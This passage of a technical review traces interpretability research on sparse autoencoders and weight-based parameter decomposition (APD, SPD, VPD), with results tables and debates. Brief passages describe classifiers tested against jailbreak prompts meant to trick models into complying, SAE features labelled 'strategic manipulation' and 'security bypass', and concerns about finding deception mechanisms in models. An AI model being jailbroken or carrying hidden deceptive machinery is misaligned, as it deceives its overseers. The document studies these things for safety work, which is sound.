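In the "random" version that rebuilt activations best, each dictionary element could still move during training, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. That limit allows an element to have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. Two unrelated directions in the Gemma model's 2,304 dimensions have a typical similarity of only 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a great deal of room for learning. The comparison shows that the standard tests can't distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one, but it doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing.

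### Different dictionaries from the same data

Conjecture had used agreement between separately trained dictionaries as a sign that they were correct. Paulo and Belrose (2025) made this comparison on a large scale in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Of the 131,000 features in an SAE for one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent also appeared in a second SAE trained the same way from different random starting weights. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, but TopK did best on the artificial data, so it is hard to say which design is better.

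By Conjecture's test, either most of the features in the Llama dictionary are not the true ones, or no unique set of true features exists. Paulo and Belrose lean towards the second reading and treat an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the disagreement look less serious. It estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others were mostly rare, responded to superficial properties of the text, and had little effect individually.

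They also found a reason why these features differ between runs. When several features lie in the same plane, two SAEs may both find the plane but learn different axes in it, much as singular value decomposition has no unique answer when two singular values are equal. Both have found real structure, but a label attached to one SAE's axis won't carry over to the other SAE. So the stable part of a dictionary deserves more trust than the 30 percent figure suggests, but a complete and unique list of features looks less attainable than it did in 2022.

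### Simpler methods on practical tasks

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful if it helped people do something they couldn't do before, a test Conjecture's founders also applied to their own research. SAEs are usually compared with linear probes, simple classifiers that each learn one direction from labelled examples. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) compared these probes with classifiers built on SAE features under difficult conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs, and found no advantage for the SAEs. Simple methods were also just as good at finding misleading patterns in a dataset. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that early results had repeatedly looked promising for SAEs until the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to do better, tried hard to find a strong alternative.

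Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained classifiers to detect requests with harmful intent, using about 4,000 prompts. Some of the prompts contained "jailbreaks", additions meant to trick a model into complying. They tested the classifiers on different prompts with new jailbreaks. The data also included harmful text with a harmless instruction, such as counting the words. The team expected SAE-based classifiers to do better on the new prompts, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

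Instead, ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on the new prompts, and the best single SAE feature did worse, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chat conversations. Classifiers with five or more features came close to perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on the new ones. The SAEs did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, but the team thought it could probably have found this without them.

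The DeepMind team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority for the time being. Their post stresses that this one experiment would not have been enough to justify this decision. Other groups had also got negative results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer them, and the few successes mostly concerned narrow or contrived tasks. The team argued that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

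### What defenders answered

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, thought the probing experiments tested the wrong thing. He argued that they tested whether classifiers cope better with unfamiliar data when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if the SAE were perfect. He added that when a method that uses no interpretability wins, the result counts against interpretability as a whole, not just SAEs.

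Another commenter argued that an SAE is supposed to find the model's own concepts, and that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. A probe trained on those labels will match them better, but the SAE feature might reveal more about the model. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE features predict what the model does next, such as refusing a request.

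These objections are good ones against a single experiment but less convincing against the whole series. A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that the accumulation of failures and known defects had changed their mind. He would have accepted slightly worse performance from the SAEs, but he thought a clear gap suggested that they had missed the relevant concept.

Marks argued that SAEs are useful for problems where nobody has the right labels. In his example, a classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies but relies partly on gender. If no data separates gender from profession, a linear probe for gender has nothing to learn from, but a person can read through the SAE features and switch off those that concern gender. He conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well on this task. He still expected the argument to hold for harder cases, such as telling whether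 a model reports what it believes or what it thinks the user believes. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

Both sides agreed that anyone who had expected SAEs to give an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's features had good reason to be disappointed. Marks had always regarded SAEs as a fancy kind of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms.

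### How laboratories use them in 2026

DeepMind kept producing SAEs after it lowered their priority. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes transcoders, which learn to imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations, and versions that span several layers.

Anthropic uses SAEs in its safety tests. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the "practical tools" it tried for investigating the model's behaviour. The others were attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude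 Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through that model, and the SAE's features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

Regular use by a leading laboratory is evidence that its researchers find SAEs helpful for forming hypotheses, which most critics never denied. It is weaker evidence about whether a simpler tool would have done as well. Researchers are also still developing SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal notes from June, calls SAEs a valuable tool and describes a new kind that works on averages over a whole conversation turn instead of on single tokens.

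## The researchers who left and their later work

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who wrote the December 2022 report, had all left Conjecture by June 2023, when *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* described them as formerly at the company. Sharkey cofounded Apollo Research and became its chief strategy officer, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme where he is a mentor. Braun also worked at Apollo.

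*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* still lists Sharkey at Apollo in January 2025. By June, he and Braun were at Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) notes that Braun and Lucius Bushnaq did most of their work on it while at Apollo.

At both organisations, Sharkey and Braun continued to work on a problem from their time at Conjecture. An SAE can separate an activation into features, but the network may not use those features. Even if it does, a list of them doesn't explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's.

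### Training on the output

An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, whether or not the rest of the network uses every part of them. Suppose an activation has a component of length 10 that later layers don't use and one of length 1 that determines the next word. Leaving out the first adds 100 to the squared error, while leaving out the second adds only 1. An SAE with room for only one of them would therefore keep the first.

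Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore changed the training goal. They put the SAE's output back into the language model, ran the remaining layers, and compared the prediction with the original one:

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ · (c₁ + c₂ + ... + c_J)

Here y is the original prediction, ŷ is the prediction with the SAE in place, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical. The second term is the usual L1 penalty.

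The SAE could still get the right answer by sending different signals through the later layers. To prevent this, another version also penalises differences between the original and new activations in those layers. The team compared three SAEs that were trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small and increased the model's prediction error by similar amounts.

| Training goal | Active features per data point | Features in use | Increase in prediction error |
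|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active features as the others. Giving it a larger dictionary or twice as much data made no noticeable difference. The SAE trained only on the output did use the loophole, since it changed the activations in later layers much more than the ordinary SAE did. The third version largely avoided this. Both new versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

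This is good evidence that ordinary SAEs use much of their dictionary to represent features that hardly affect the output. But like ordinary SAEs, the new ones give a list of directions for one layer and don't explain what happens between layers.

### Splitting the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) explains why the steps between layers are hard to recover from SAEs. Only a few features are active at a time, but the connections between them need not be as sparse. Two layers with 10,000 features each have 100 million possible connections. Larger dictionaries also tend to divide a feature into several narrower ones (feature splitting), which makes the description of the connections longer even though the layer itself is the same.

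SAEs also don't explain why features point in the directions they do. In 2024, a team that included Sharkey found an Einstein feature that pointed in a similar direction to features for physics, German things and famous people. Braun and colleagues suspect that it points towards physics because the network applies its machinery for physics to that part of the activation. If so, it would be better to look for the machinery than for the feature.

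They proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits the network's weights instead of its activations. Each component is a full set of weights for the whole network, mostly close to zero, and the components add up to the original weights. One component can involve many neurons in several layers. Training minimises three quantities:

- **Faithfulness:** the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
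- **Minimality:** the difference in output when the network runs with only the k components that seem to matter most for the current input. APD estimates this from gradients, which measure how a small change in the weights would affect the output.
- **Simplicity:** the sum of σᵖ over the singular values σ of the active components' matrices, where p is between 0 and 1.

The simplicity term penalises matrices with many separate input and output directions. With p = 1/2, the penalty is 1 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 0, and about 1.41 for one with 0.5 and 0.5. Without this term, a single component containing the whole network would be a perfect solution.

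The team tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. The first, taken from *Toy Models of Superposition*, squeezes its inputs into fewer dimensions and rebuilds them:

rebuilt x = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one input feature. If only one feature is present, the network needs only that column, because the ReLU removes the interference with the others. A correct decomposition therefore gives each column its own component. Singular value decomposition can't do this for five features in two dimensions.

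The team checked the result with the mean max cosine similarity from Conjecture's December report, which they cite. It was 0.998 for five features in two dimensions and 0.996 for 40 features in ten. The learned columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions but had only about 89 and 94 percent of the correct length, which is similar to the shrinkage in SAEs. The smaller test was also very brittle, and APD succeeded only after a special adjustment.

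A harder network computed x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. APD had 130 components available and found one for each of the 100 functions. The team then deleted half of the components at random. This usually changed the output little if the components for the active inputs remained, and a lot if they didn't. But some components also computed part of a second function, and this happened more often when the team divided the 50 neurons between two layers.

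APD needed far too much memory for real models, since every component takes as much as the whole network. It was also sensitive to its settings. For example, researchers had to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses, and a wrong choice could spread one mechanism over several components. The team saw two ways forward, improving the method or using its principles to design networks that are easier to take apart. The second resembles the fallback in Conjecture's December report.

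### Removing parts at random

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) reduced the method's computational demands by splitting each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form u·vᵀ. Each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to another, as in a singular value decomposition, but the directions needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, one subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for a full matrix.

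SPD also replaced the choice of k with a test of whether the network can do without each subcomponent. A small added network predicts a causal importance g for every subcomponent on every input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and checks whether the output stays the same. The full objective is

L = faithfulness + β₁ · (output error) + β₂ · (output error, one layer at a time) + β₃ · (sum of all gᵖ)

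The method includes a check one layer at a time because randomly changing every layer at once makes the training signal noisy. The last term pushes the importances towards zero. Without it, the method could mark every subcomponent as necessary and still pass every test.

Removing subcomponents partially and at random catches mistakes that removing everything at once would miss. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. If you delete both, nothing changes, so both look unnecessary. If you multiply them by independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the output shifts up or down by 1 on average. Training therefore has to treat both as important or find a decomposition in which they don't cancel.

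The same penalty discourages feature splitting. If SPD splits a necessary subcomponent in two, the network still requires both halves, so the penalty roughly doubles.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones that they had found unmanageable with APD. In the test with five features, SPD used five of its 20 subcomponents, one for each feature, and shrank the other 15 almost to zero, according to Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*. SPD also eliminated the shrinkage of the useful components. Goodfire says the method was still fairly sensitive to its settings and that the team had tested it only where they knew what to look for.

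*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to transformers. One test used a two-layer model trained on induction, the task of finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting what came after it. Another used GPT-2 small and only two sentences, about the sports played by Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. The paper warns that when a decomposition covers so little of a model, training can use the idle components to build a new, smaller mechanism that produces the same answers but is no evidence of how the original model works.

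### Looking for the worst case

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), with Sharkey as last author, describes this group's first decomposition of a full language model. The researchers trained the model themselves, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

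Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant subcomponents, which random removal seldom finds. Suppose 100 such subcomponents each shift an output by 1, half of them up and half down. With random multipliers, the shifts mostly cancel out and typically move the output by about 3. An adversarial search that removes all the upward shifts and keeps the downward ones moves it by 50.

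Two of the five terms in VPD's objective measure how much the output changes when subcomponents are removed, one at random and the other adversarially. A third penalizes importance, and a fourth keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The random and adversarial tests can also remove any remaining difference between that sum and the original weights, so important computation there can't go undetected.

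The fifth term addresses a weakness of the form u·vᵀ, which is that one subcomponent can do several unrelated jobs. For every use of a subcomponent, the term charges

gᵖ · log₂(1 + total use in the batch)

If one subcomponent does two jobs, each needed 7 times, the penalty is 14 · log₂(15), or about 55. For two subcomponents with one job each, the total is 2 · 7 · log₂(8) = 42, so the penalty favours specialisation. Even with the penalty, some subcomponents still seemed to do one thing when the incoming signal was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

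The team started with 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 for each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of subcomponents.

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction error | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones partly removed at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
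| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far into training the original model predicted equally well. With only the important subcomponents, the model performs as it did about a tenth of the way through. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this is similar to the 10 percent OpenAI recovered when it replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features. Their own figures are for the whole model, though it is tiny and hard to compare with GPT-4 in this way.

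A commenter on *Sparsify*, a research agenda posted on LessWrong, had bet that mild changes to SAEs wouldn't produce short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75 percent of training compute. VPD is a bigger change, but it doesn't produce such explanations either. It passes 75 percent only with all its subcomponents switched on, and an explanation that uses all of them isn't short.

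The decomposition did worse in the adversarial tests, where an opponent improves its choice step by step. The divergence from the original predictions grew from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. If the divergence is measured in the usual way, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most about 10.8, so the predictions after 160 steps were much worse than blind guessing. The team says the decomposition isn't robust to an opponent this strong. It also argues that complete robustness might not be desirable, but anyone basing a safety case on this method would have to specify how much robustness is enough.

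### What the subcomponents do

Bushnaq and colleagues found that most subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text. The attention results are the most interesting because SAEs and transcoders have not worked well there. An attention layer has several heads that use information from earlier words, and the model can spread one job over several heads. Using VPD, the team found subcomponents that span multiple heads. One pair, for example, responds when "it" comes with a verb such as "is". As a proof of concept, the team also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

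In a comparison on the MLP layers, VPD predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active elements. But the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer separately, while VPD was trained on the model's output. When the team trained both for the same goal, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it did better when the test differed from the training goal.

The team announced the paper in a forum post of the same title, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and said it considered the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. A reader was concerned that the method relies on each mechanism being needed for only a few tokens. Machinery for deception might be rare in ordinary text but active much of the time in a model trained to act as an assistant. The team replied that VPD can find mechanisms in constant use. For example, it had described attention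 to the previous token, which the model uses on nearly every token, with just two subcomponents. But the team conceded that the method would have difficulty separating the mechanisms in a layer if there were many of them and all were constantly active.

This is a real limit, because VPD learns what belongs together from differences in when each part is needed. If a dangerous mechanism always ran alongside a harmless one, VPD would have no basis for separating them.

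The claim about readiness also needs testing on larger models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, puts the largest demonstrations at around 100 million parameters, ten to a thousand times smaller than the Gemma 2 models that already have public SAEs. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), from the same month, describes parameter decomposition on Gemma-2-2B and on Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. It trains a decomposition of the activations alongside one of the weights. It mentions using a single importance network for a whole model only in an experiment on GPT-2 small, so the work on the larger models may cover only parts of them.

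### Back to the polytopes' question

Sharkey and Braun helped write the polytope post, which argued that directions can't describe how a network uses its nonlinearities. In 2026, they and their colleagues made a similar criticism, that researchers had learned a lot about networks' representations but little about how weights and nonlinearities compute with them. They present parameter decomposition as an answer to the problems of SAEs and related methods. The shared authors and similar criticism suggest that parameter decomposition also continues the polytope work, but this is an inference.

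The two approaches do have something in common mathematically. Inside a polytope, a ReLU network applies one affine map, made from the weights of the neurons that are on. Parameter decomposition also asks which weights the network uses on a given input. The earlier network with two neurons shows the overlap:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

For the input (0.5, 0.25), the second neuron is off. Multiplying its weights by any number m between 0 and 1 gives ReLU(0.75m − 1), which is still zero, so those weights are unimportant. For the input (2, 1), it gives ReLU(3m − 1), which depends on m, so they are important. Here, the importances match the spline codes 10 and 11.

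The spline code and the set of important weights don't always match. The neuron ReLU(1 − x) is off at x = 2, so its digit in the code is 0. But if we remove its weight, it outputs 1. The weight is important because it keeps the neuron off, which the spline code can't show. A neuron can also switch on with so little effect on the output that its weights remain unimportant. The spline code still counts this as a polytope boundary, but parameter decomposition ignores it. This helps with the problem of having far too many polytopes, because inputs from many of them can share the same short list of important subcomponents.

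However, such a list doesn't explain the nonlinear step. In the example, it shows that the second neuron's weights matter at (2, 1) but not at (0.5, 0.25). To learn that they start to matter where x1 + x2 exceeds 1, we still have to look at the ReLU and the bias. APD and SPD don't decompose biases and treat them as always active.

VPD likewise leaves the model's nonlinear functions in place and divides up the weights around them. When several subcomponents feed the same neuron, its output depends on their sum, so their effects can't simply be described one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues include what they call a preliminary investigation of these nonlinear interactions.
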